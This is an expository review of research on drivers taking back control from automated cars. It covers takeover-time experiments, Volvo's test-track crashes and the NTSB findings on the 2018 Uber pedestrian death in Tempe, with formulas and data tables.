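None of the original Delft clips contained an emergency. A visible hazard might sharpen a driver's attention, or it might hold the driver's gaze so that they miss other cars. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, tested this with 32 participants and clips that sometimes ended with a stationary car 19 to 22 metres ahead in their lane. At 100 km/h, they would hit it in less than a second, too soon to stop. The participants had to choose whether to swerve left, swerve right, only brake, or leave the car to drive itself. They then rebuilt the scene as before.

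The hazard made little difference to how well participants rebuilt the traffic scene, except in the 1-second clips, where they placed cars less accurately when there was a hazard. At the end of those clips, 10 per cent were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a hazard, compared with 48 per cent when there was none. In clips of 3 seconds or more, participants had time to look at both the hazard and the mirror.

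Participants who were better at counting and placing the cars did not make better decisions, although those who judged speeds more accurately tended to. In scenes where a car blocked the left lane, participants correctly chose to swerve right 90 times, but in 31 per cent of those cases they then placed no car nearby on the left. Guessing cannot explain this, because when only one neighbouring lane was free, participants who chose to swerve picked that lane 189 times and the blocked one only 4 times. Those who left out the blocking car may have forgotten it by the time they rebuilt the scene, or noticed it without being able to say exactly where it was. In either case, the rebuilding task does not measure all the knowledge people can act on.

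Participants decided correctly 75 to 80 per cent of the time in hazard clips of 3 to 9 seconds. Longer viewing hardly helped, probably because the clips showed only near the end which lanes were blocked. Lu and colleagues conclude that carmakers should automate such decisions where possible, for example with emergency braking or automatic swerving. Their scoring somewhat understates how well participants did, because it counts braking as wrong when a lane was free, even though braking would still have softened the crash. This accounted for 76 of the 110 wrong choices across all the hazard clips, including the 1-second ones. In the rest, participants steered into an occupied lane 16 times and saw no need to act 18 times.

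A driver can therefore make a reasonable emergency decision well before understanding the whole scene. Braking for an obstacle straight ahead requires less knowledge of the scene than swerving does. Anticipating a pedestrian behind a parked van takes even longer, because nothing visible yet requires a response.

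## Taking back the wheel when the car asks

The people in the Delft video experiments chose a response but never had to carry it out. In a real takeover, the driver also has to put down a phone or a book, find the wheel and pedals, and control a moving car. Researchers usually study takeovers in a simulator that drives itself while the participant does something else. An alarm sounds a fixed number of seconds before a hazard, and sensors record the first deliberate steering or braking.

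### Five seconds of warning or seven

*How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known version of this experiment, run at the Technical University of Munich with BMW. Drivers in a motion simulator, travelling at 120 km/h and busy with another task, received a takeover request 5 or 7 seconds before the hazard. Their eyes began to move after about 0.5 seconds, their hands were on the wheel at about 1.5 seconds, and they checked the mirrors at about 3 seconds. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis from Delft (Liang, 2026), lists their first steering or braking at 2.10 seconds on average with the shorter warning and 2.89 seconds with the longer one.

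Drivers given two more seconds of warning therefore took about 0.8 seconds longer to act, which left 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. They probably spent most of the extra 0.8 seconds looking and deciding. In Gold and Bengler's 2014 figures for the same two warning times, the longer warning delayed the first look at the road by only 0.2 seconds and the return of the hands to the wheel by 0.3 seconds.

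The time left after the first input determines how hard the driver has to brake or steer. Suppose the hazard is a stationary car, and *T* seconds remain until impact at the current speed *v*. To stop just short of it, the driver has to slow down at a rate of

deceleration = *v* / 2*T*

To move sideways by a distance *y* instead, swinging out for half the time and straightening up for the other half, the car needs

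sideways acceleration = 4*y* / *T*²

The table applies these formulas to the average driver in each group, with a sideways move of 3.5 metres, about one lane.

| | 5 s warning | 7 s warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Deceleration needed to stop | 5.7 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration needed to swerve | 1.7 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |

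### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Gold and colleagues found that drivers given the shorter warning decided and reacted faster but generally did worse, steering and braking more harshly. Part of the reason is that a driver with less time left has to brake and steer harder, as the table shows. But all four values in the table are within what tyres can deliver on a dry road, so a driver who used the remaining time well would not need to brake or steer violently. Liang and colleagues report that people under time pressure tend to overreact. They may also act before they know whether the next lane is free. In the Munich experiment, drivers' first mirror check came, on average, no earlier than their first steering or braking.

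Drivers can also take over quickly without doing anything useful. In an earlier experiment by Timotej Gruden and colleagues, some drivers pressed the brake pedal, which counted as taking over, and then did nothing more to avoid the collision. Sanghavi and colleagues found that people reacted fastest when they had 3 seconds of warning, but most safely and with the least effort when they had 7 seconds.

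Liang's thesis suggests that the speed and quality of a takeover depend partly on different things. In a simulator experiment, drivers who were more aware of their surroundings made quicker first responses, such as looking back at the road. How well they then drove depended more on spare capacity, the margin between what drivers can do and what the situation demands. Drivers who felt they had little spare capacity tended to brake harder and took longer to first look at a side mirror. These are correlations, so hard braking may have made some drivers feel overstretched afterwards.

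### How long the steering takes to settle

Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, when they have just begun to drive again. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured what happened after that input in 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments, one with 30 drivers and one with 28. The drivers played a number puzzle on a phone while the car drove through a city. A tone and a countdown then gave them five seconds to take over.

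The researchers divided the period after each takeover into short windows. They counted a measure as settled from the first window that did not differ significantly from any later one. The drivers' eyes settled on the road within about 2 seconds. Steering took about 8 seconds to settle, and speed took 8 to 10. Skin conductance, which rises with stress, had still not settled when the measurements ended.

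This method could not detect very slow settling, because the last window began only 12 seconds after the takeover. "Settled" also does not necessarily mean "back to normal", since the analysis did not compare the drivers' steering with their own ordinary driving. But every takeover came just before something demanding, such as a pedestrian crossing or a complicated junction, so the road required some of the early steering and braking.

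Other measures give longer times. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt fully in control. On average, this took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. In another experiment that Gruden and colleagues cite, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane, and this continued for over five minutes.

Gruden and colleagues argue that a warning should give drivers enough time both to react and to settle their steering. Adding 8 seconds for settling to a typical takeover time of just under 3 seconds gives about 11 seconds. Drivers need less time than that to avoid a single obstacle, since they can brake or steer round it before their steering has settled. The longer warning makes more sense if a second hazard may follow the first.

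### Takeovers without an emergency

Many requests on real roads will be routine, for example because the motorway is about to end. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes an experiment on such takeovers, which he also published with Neville Stanton. At the University of Southampton, 26 people sat in a simulator built from a Jaguar, which drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). Occasionally a voice said "please resume control". There was no hazard or deadline, and the researchers told drivers to take over only when they felt it was safe. On one trip the drivers had nothing else to do, and on another they read *National Geographic*.

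| | Median | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do | 4.6 s | 1.97 s | 25.75 s |
| Reading a magazine | 6.1 s | 3.18 s | 20.99 s |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median response time, but the slowest response came from someone with nothing to read. These times therefore reflect when people choose to take over more than how quickly they can.

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the medians were 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than in experiments with time pressure. Part of that gap may come from the measurement. The Southampton researchers stopped the clock when the driver pressed a button on a tablet in the centre console, whereas most others stopped it at the first steering or braking. The frequent requests probably shortened the response times, because the car asked the driver to take control or give it back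 every 30 to 45 seconds, which gave the drivers far more recent practice than the owner of a real car would have.

### What makes takeovers slower or faster

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds. Each time is the average for a group of people under one set of conditions, or an estimate of that average from the median, so the slowest individuals took longer still. Liang and colleagues call them "520 takeover cases", which makes the range look like a range of individual takeover times.

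The team estimated the effect of each condition in two main ways. They averaged the differences within experiments that compared conditions directly, and fitted a statistical model to all 520 values. In the table, a plus sign means a slower takeover.

| Condition | Direct comparisons | Model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or lower urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
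| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not included |
| Audible alert | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibrating alert | −1.41 s | −0.35 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |

The direct comparisons for alerts are between sound or vibration and a purely visual signal. Each of them, like the direct comparison for traffic, uses at most five experiments. The model compares alerts that include sound or vibration with all alerts that do not.

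Urgency has the largest effect in the model. Summala distinguished drivers' ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so. Zhang and colleagues draw on this distinction to conclude that people with more time use it to look around and get comfortable. The same distinction could also explain why they found no clear effect of age, even though some experiments compared people in their early twenties with people of about 70. Older drivers have slower basic reactions but may compensate by taking over promptly when they could wait.

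Holding a device probably matters because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and processing the alert. The model's estimate is less than half the other estimate, perhaps because the model separates the effect of holding a phone from the effect of looking at it. For urgent takeovers, Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks and putting any permitted tasks on a mounted display.

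Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, and in 92 of the 129 experiments the same people went through more than one condition. This suggests that published averages underestimate how long a driver's first takeover takes.

The model uses the logarithm of takeover time, so its effects multiply. Its baseline is an urgent takeover from conditional automation with an audible alert, a hands-free visual task and no other traffic to consider, for which it predicts 2.15 seconds. Low urgency multiplies this by 1.59, a handheld device by 1.26 and other traffic by 1.20:

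2.15 × 1.59 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 5.2 s

Better alarms can recover only some of this time. Adding the hazard's location to an alert barely sped up drivers' responses, although it might help them respond well. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving drivers more time, with sensors that detect hazards farther ahead or cars that warn one another.

### Why the average misleads

Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but a few take much longer, so the distribution of takeover times has a long right tail. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape and allows only positive times.

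Take an invented group of drivers whose takeover times are lognormal, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. These are realistic values, since young drivers in medium traffic in one of the experiments Liang lists had a mean of 3.32 and a standard deviation of 1.44. The logarithm of the times then has a variance and mean of

σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 / 3)²) = 0.223

μ = ln 3 − σ² / 2 = 0.987

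and the time that a given share of drivers exceed is

*t* = e^(μ + *z*σ)

where *z* comes from the ordinary bell curve and is 1.645 for one driver in 20 and 2.326 for one in 100. The last column below shows what a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would predict.

| Share of drivers who take longer | Lognormal | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.7 s | 3.0 s |
| 1 in 20 | 5.8 s | 5.5 s |
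| 1 in 100 | 8.1 s | 6.5 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.6 s | 7.6 s |

These drivers took a mean of 3 seconds to respond, and only about one in 50 would exceed a 7-second budget, but about one in ten would miss the 4.9-second deadline, calculated earlier, for braking to a stop from 120 km/h.

Anything that slows the average driver is likely to slow the slowest drivers by more. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times in an experiment. If both measures rise by a third in the invented group, the mean grows by 1 second, but the time that one driver in 100 exceeds grows by 2.7 seconds.

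Real experiments can also miss the most extreme cases, because participants who never respond have no takeover time and are left out of the average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and say that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget. Eriksson proposes that carmakers plan for drivers from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as designers commonly do for body size, but this would still leave out the slowest 5% of drivers.

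### How much warning to give

Liang and colleagues found that researchers who tested fixed time budgets have recommended between 5 and 15 seconds. The 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157 is in the middle of that range. The recommendations differ partly because the studies varied in speed, traffic and participants, and partly because the researchers had different goals. One team wanted takeovers to be both safe and efficient, and accepted 10 seconds. Another asked older people for their preference, and they chose 45 seconds over 15.

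The recommendations also depend on which time budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang lists, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Such results show that a shorter budget was worse, or that the only one tested was acceptable or too short, but they cannot show at what point more time would stop helping.

Liang and colleagues define the budget as the takeover time plus a buffer for the manoeuvre. Across the experiments with usable figures, the recommended budgets contained an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6 seconds. But the 2.65 seconds is for a typical driver, and slower drivers use up part of the buffer before they start to act. In the invented group above, a driver slower than 99% of the group would have about 0.6 seconds of an 8.65-second budget left when they started to act.

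An adaptive time budget is meant to solve this problem. Before issuing the request, the car predicts how long this driver will take to respond in the current situation, then adds a buffer. Liang and colleagues say the best-tested inputs for the prediction are the driver's physical readiness and where the driver is looking, and they recommend adding traffic conditions when the car has that information. In Liang's simulator experiment, buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds gave the best combination of safety and comfort, and drivers preferred similar buffers in light and heavy traffic. With a buffer of 5.5 seconds, a driver likely to respond in 2.5 seconds would get 8 seconds of warning, and one likely to need 5 seconds would get 10.5.

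Predicting takeover time is difficult, however. The most accurate of Liang's models was wrong by 0.88 seconds on average, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 29 metres. It also used information that a car would not have in advance, such as how soon the driver checked a side mirror. A model that used only the drivers' personal characteristics was wrong by about a second. Average error is also a poor measure of how well a model identifies the rare driver who needs 10 seconds, for whom an adaptive budget would matter most.

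The car also has to identify the problem early enough. At 120 km/h, a 10.5-second warning has to start 350 metres before the limit. That is feasible for roadworks on a map or the end of a motorway, but perhaps not for a lorry that has just broken down round a bend. Liang restricts the method to limits the car can predict, and says that for sudden hazards the car must brake or make itself safe without the driver.

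Warning the driver too early may also do harm. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that as the time budget grows, takeover outcomes improve, level off and then slowly get worse. They have not measured this pattern and call for experiments to do so. They expect safety to stay high even as outcomes get worse, with the losses mainly in efficiency and the driver's experience. The evidence against short budgets is therefore much stronger than that against long ones.

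### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 experiments in Zhang's analysis used a real car. A simulator lets researchers repeat the same emergency without risk, but this may also make participants less eager to respond. Eriksson tested this by repeating his experiment on two English motorways with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S, which steered and controlled its speed by itself. The median takeover time was 3.1 seconds, compared with 4.6 in the simulator. The slowest driver took 15.4 seconds.

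The real danger may explain the faster responses, but the two groups differed in other ways. The Tesla drivers had taken extended driver training and had used driver assistance before. They could take over with the pedals, the wheel or a stalk beside it, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. A safety driver sat next to the Tesla drivers, ready to prompt them.

Eriksson also reports a correlation of 0.97 between times on the road and in the simulator, and concludes that simulators are a valid research tool. However, he sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, which produces a high correlation between almost any two sets. The correlation supports the claim that both distributions have a similar shape, including the long tail, but not that a person who is slow in a simulator will be slow on the road.

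Response times recorded in road tests of automated cars look faster still. In 1,143 takeovers by test drivers in California, the average response times for four manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But test drivers are there to watch the car, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a magazine would respond.

Simulator experiments can also make people look quicker than they would be on real roads. Participants know they are in an experiment and can expect something to happen soon. In Zhang's direct comparisons, drivers who could anticipate the request took over about half a second faster. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect, such as the delay from holding a phone, is more likely to carry over to real roads than the exact number of seconds. They could not estimate the effects of drowsiness or of how long the car had been driving itself, because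 too few of the experiments recorded them.

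## Watching the road and still crashing: Volvo's test-track experiments

In most takeover experiments the car warns the driver, but a car with driver assistance may not, because it cannot warn anyone about an obstacle it has not recognised. The driver has to see the obstacle, realise that the car will not avoid it, and act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do this after half an hour of almost faultless automated driving. Of the 76 drivers who had to avoid an obstacle themselves, 21 (28 per cent) hit it while looking at it.

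### Half an hour behind another car

All 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars, though not on automated driving or as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car round a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. The Volvo automatically steered and kept a constant gap to the car in front. A safety driver and a test leader rode in the back. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved round an obstacle in the lane, either a balloon made to resemble a stationary car or a full garbage bag.

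The researchers told 30 participants to supervise the car but said little about its limits and never reminded them to pay attention. For this group, the car braked automatically two seconds before impact, so a crash was impossible. Only one person steered before the car braked. During the half-hour drive, 11 of the 30 looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

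For the other 76, the car did not brake or give a warning. Sixteen had read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility for safety. Sixty had received half an hour of training, in which they were explicitly told that the car did not detect objects on the road. All 76 got a reminder if they looked away for too long, and 30 also got one if they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds. The test leader watched the driver on video and triggered the reminders to imitate driver monitoring systems, which use sensors to check a driver's eyes or hands and give warnings.

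The reminders succeeded in keeping eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, these drivers were looking ahead 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the group without reminders. But crashes were common under every set of conditions:

| Preparation | Hands-on-wheel rule | Obstacle | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | No | Bag | 4 of 15 |
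| Training | No | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Car | 5 of 15 |

The differences between the rows are small enough to be due to chance. The overall figure is also imprecise, because with a sample of 76, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 per cent.

### The last eleven seconds

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of the 76 drivers to time what each one did. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the Volvo reached it, as the road curved over a crest. With 8 seconds left, the road straightened and the car in front hid the obstacle again. That car began to swerve with about 3.5 seconds left, and the obstacle was in full view by 2.5 seconds.

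An alert driver had enough time to stop, though not much. A driver who saw the obstacle from 60 metres away was roughly 3 seconds from impact. Hard braking from 70 km/h takes about 24 metres, which left 1.9 seconds to start braking. Most drivers steered instead. Only six of the 55 who avoided the obstacle braked at all, and none of the drivers who crashed braked.

The drivers who crashed were generally later to show surprise, put their hands on the wheel and start steering. About a third of them never touched the wheel, and about half never steered. After the event, all 76 drivers rated how far they had trusted the car to handle it, and their ratings differed sharply. The times below are medians, counted back from the moment the car reached the obstacle.

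| | Low trust (26 drivers) | High trust (46 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 s before | 7.6 s before |
| Hands on wheel, if not already there | 2.4 s before | 1.2 s before |
| Start of steering | 1.9 s before | 1.1 s before |
| Crashes | 0 | 21 |

The remaining four drivers gave middling ratings, and none of them crashed.

As a group, the high-trust drivers showed surprise as early as the low-trust drivers but began to steer 0.8 seconds later. If the car had to move 2 metres sideways and straighten up again, the formula from the previous section gives a sideways acceleration of 2.2 m/s² for a driver who starts steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and 6.6 m/s² for one who starts at 1.1 seconds. The higher figure is close to the most tyres can deliver on a dry road.

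Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no detectable difference. Among the 60 drivers who had received the training, those with the hands-on-wheel rule started steering at a median of 1.3 seconds before the obstacle, and those without it at 1.6 seconds. Nine of 30 crashed with the rule and seven of 30 without it. The groups were too small to rule out a real benefit, as the figures are compatible with anything from 16 percentage points fewer crashes with the rule to 29 more. The results also apply only to an obstacle straight ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues say that hands on the wheel may help when the car steers wrongly, and they cite an experiment in which drivers dealt better with a lane drift if the car made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look at the road.

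### Expecting the car to act

In interviews after the drive, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Most of those who did not crash had not expected this or had been unsure. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go round it. Others pointed to the previous half-hour, in which the car had kept its lane and distance without a mistake.

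Pipkorn and colleagues explain the crashes with predictive processing, a theory in which drivers brake or steer once enough surprise has built up, as in the models described earlier. A driver who believes the car is about to brake expects the obstacle to grow in the windscreen for a while first, so its growth is less surprising. Evidence that something is wrong starts to accumulate only when the car fails to slow down. With 2.5 seconds of clear view, waiting to see whether the car brakes can use up all the time available. An earlier simulator experiment by Giulio Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fits this account. In it, the car ahead braked after some drivers' adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead) had failed without warning. These drivers braked later than those using ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves.

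Some of the drivers may not have taken in what they were looking at. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle until the car in front swerved, although the videos show they had their eyes on the road when the obstacle first came into view. Victor and colleagues consider this possibility but favour wrong predictions as the explanation. Both could also contribute to the same crash, since a driver who first notices an obstacle 3 seconds away has very little time to wait for the car to respond.

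The trust ratings are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because drivers gave them after the event. Drivers who had just hit a garbage bag had a reason to say they had trusted the car, while steering round it showed the others that the car would not avoid it. The interviews have the same weakness. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore describe trust and crashing as associated, without claiming that one caused the other.

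### Warning signs before the obstacle

In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) analysed the eye movements of 54 of the drivers, which were recorded during the half-hour drive and so do not depend on what drivers said afterwards. They found three patterns associated with crashing. The most common, seen in 70 per cent of those who crashed, was spending too little time looking at the road ahead. Other drivers kept their gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road, and some were slow to look back at the road after a reminder.

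A fixed gaze is a problem for driver monitoring because a system that measures only how long drivers look at the road would give these drivers a high score. Tivesten and colleagues combined measures of all three patterns in an algorithm that very accurately identified the drivers who crashed. They propose that cars could run it continuously and limit or switch off the assistance when a driver is not engaged enough. The study had 54 drivers, who all faced the same kind of event, so the algorithm still needs to be tested on other people and other hazards.

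### Objections to the test-track results

The Volvo experiments had no comparison group driving manually, so the obstacle might have been too difficult for anyone to avoid reliably. Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), reports a follow-up that largely rules this out. Drivers met the same swerve and obstacle after 30 minutes of either adaptive cruise control, which left the steering to them, or conditional automation, which issued a takeover request 18 or 9 seconds before the obstacle. Nobody crashed, including the drivers with adaptive cruise control, so the event was avoidable without a takeover request. Drivers who received the 18-second request often began braking before the obstacle became visible.

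The follow-up also supports the expectation explanation, since in both versions it was clear who had to steer. But it does not isolate expectation. A takeover request also attracts the driver's attention and gives them time to prepare, and people who have been steering for half an hour already have their hands on the wheel and are following the road.

Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than other people would. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) tested 96 members of the public in the United States in a modified Infiniti. In one event, drivers suddenly came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view. Several were watching the road but did not brake, and later said they had wanted to "see what the car would do". The behaviour was similar to that in Sweden, but waiting did less harm because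 the adaptive cruise control could slow the car. Training that overstated or understated the steering system's abilities did not change response times, but drivers whose training overstated them had their hands off the wheel more often on public roads.

The staging could have made drivers more passive than they would be in traffic. They knew they were in a study, with a safety driver behind them, and a few said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Drivers hit the balloon car about as often as the garbage bag (8 of 30, compared with 13 of 46), so the results cannot be explained only by drivers thinking a bag was not worth swerving for, though the balloon did not look much like a real car. Russell and colleagues also had a safety driver in the back seat, so their experiment does not show whether drivers would wait as long when alone.

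Using the car for months rather than half an hour could strengthen a driver's trust if nothing goes wrong, or weaken it if the car makes visible mistakes. The Volvo drove more smoothly than many cars with driver assistance, and Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that less precise lane keeping would lead drivers to steer more often and trust the system less. But one mistake may not be enough to weaken trust. For the 16 drivers who had read the manual, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of them did nothing, and five of the 16 hit the bag 15 minutes later. When drivers didn't intervene, the car eventually steered back by itself, which may have reassured them that it could correct its own errors.

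The experiments therefore show that watchful, instructed drivers can fail in this way, but the 28 per cent does not estimate how often they would do so on real roads.

### Hazards seen on time but acted on late

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between seeing and acting. In the experiment, 48 people drove through a simulated British town at 30 mph (48 km/h), by day and after dark. On some drives they controlled the car themselves, and on others driver assistance steered and maintained the speed while their hands were off the wheel. The researchers told them that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across their path. Half of these hazards developed into a real danger, and the rest stopped in time.

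Drivers looked at every hazard equally early in both modes, except for a pedestrian who stopped at the kerb, whom they looked at sooner with driver assistance. Lee and colleagues suspect this difference was chance. Darkness delayed the first look at pedestrians coming from the left but did not significantly change when drivers responded to any of the real dangers.

Driver assistance delayed drivers' responses. The table shows when drivers first braked or steered, on average, relative to the moment the hazard became a real danger, such as when the pedestrian stepped into the road.

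| Hazard | Manual driving | Driver assistance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels 13 metres during a one-second delay. People driving manually were also more likely to brake or steer for pedestrians who stayed on the pavement, which suggests they were acting on what might happen next.

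Lee and colleagues suggest that the participants may have expected the system to respond despite what they had been told, as in the Volvo experiments, or that moving their hands back to the wheel took extra time. Misplaced trust is a less convincing explanation here than in the Volvo experiments, because the participants met a hazard every minute and could see each time that the car did not respond. The paper does not report their trust ratings, so it does not test this explanation directly.

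The instructions may also account for some of the delay. Lee and colleagues asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, and touching the brake or turning the wheel switched it off. Slowing down early for a pedestrian who might stop anyway is little trouble for a manual driver, but these participants had to interrupt the automation and then turn it back on. Owners of real cars face the same inconvenience if a precautionary touch of the brake switches the assistance off.

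## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat, alone in the car. The drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track had been watching the road, but Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the impact.

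The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the report, Uber intended its system for Level 4, or driverless, operation, but during testing the operator had to watch the road at all times and step in without being prompted, as a driver must when using driver assistance.

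### What the software made of the pedestrian

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the left, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The radar detected her when the car was 107 metres away.

The software classified each object before predicting its path. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. An unknown object had no likely goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software also used an object's earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever the classification changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore lost the record of her walking towards the car's lane.

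| Time before impact | Speed | Distance | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | 100 m | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | 72 to 52 m | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the left lane or stationary |
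| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | 28 m | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds are the NTSB's, and the others follow approximately from the recorded speeds.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because it assigned that goal only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. It could have predicted the crossing from her movement only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing away from crosswalks.

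### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object. By 1.2 seconds, Herzberg was too far into the lane for the car to pass on that side. The software registered an emergency but took no action for one second.

Uber had built in this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator was supposed to take over if it was. The car gave no signal that the delay had begun. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, after the delay the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 4 metres from Herzberg. The car was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn, and it hit her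 at 63 km/h.

The software could not brake harder than 7 m/s² or increase deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second (5 m/s³). When the emergency began, stopping within 22 metres required about 8.4 m/s², which the tyres could deliver but the software did not allow. The second limit was even more restrictive, because braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. Even if the software had started braking without delay, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 56 km/h with both limits in place. Uber later raised the second limit to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

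The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. According to the NTSB, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three.

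Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### How long an attentive operator would have had

The moment when the radar detected Herzberg is a poor starting point for judging a human driver's response. The car was then finishing a long bend and had not yet come out from under a motorway bridge, and drivers in a bend do not usually look outside their lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left. The NTSB considers that an attentive driver's normal scanning would have included her from that point.

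It is less certain when such a driver would have noticed Herzberg. Four nights after the crash, police had an officer in dark clothing stand at the roadside holding a bicycle. A second officer, driving the Uber car towards the site, could see the first from 194 metres. The second officer was travelling at 8 km/h and knew what to look for, so the test establishes that Herzberg was visible but not when an unsuspecting driver would have spotted her. She appears in the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much better there than the video suggests.

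The time available to start braking is

time available = (distance − braking distance) / speed

Police found that the car could slow at about 9 m/s² on that road, which gives a braking distance of roughly 22 metres.

| Starting point | Time before impact | Distance | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detects Herzberg | 5.6 s | 107 m | 4.2 s |
| Car reaches the straight | 3.9 s | 74 m | 2.6 s |
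| Herzberg appears in the video | 2 s | 38 m | 0.8 s |
| Vasquez looks up | 1 s | 19 m | None |

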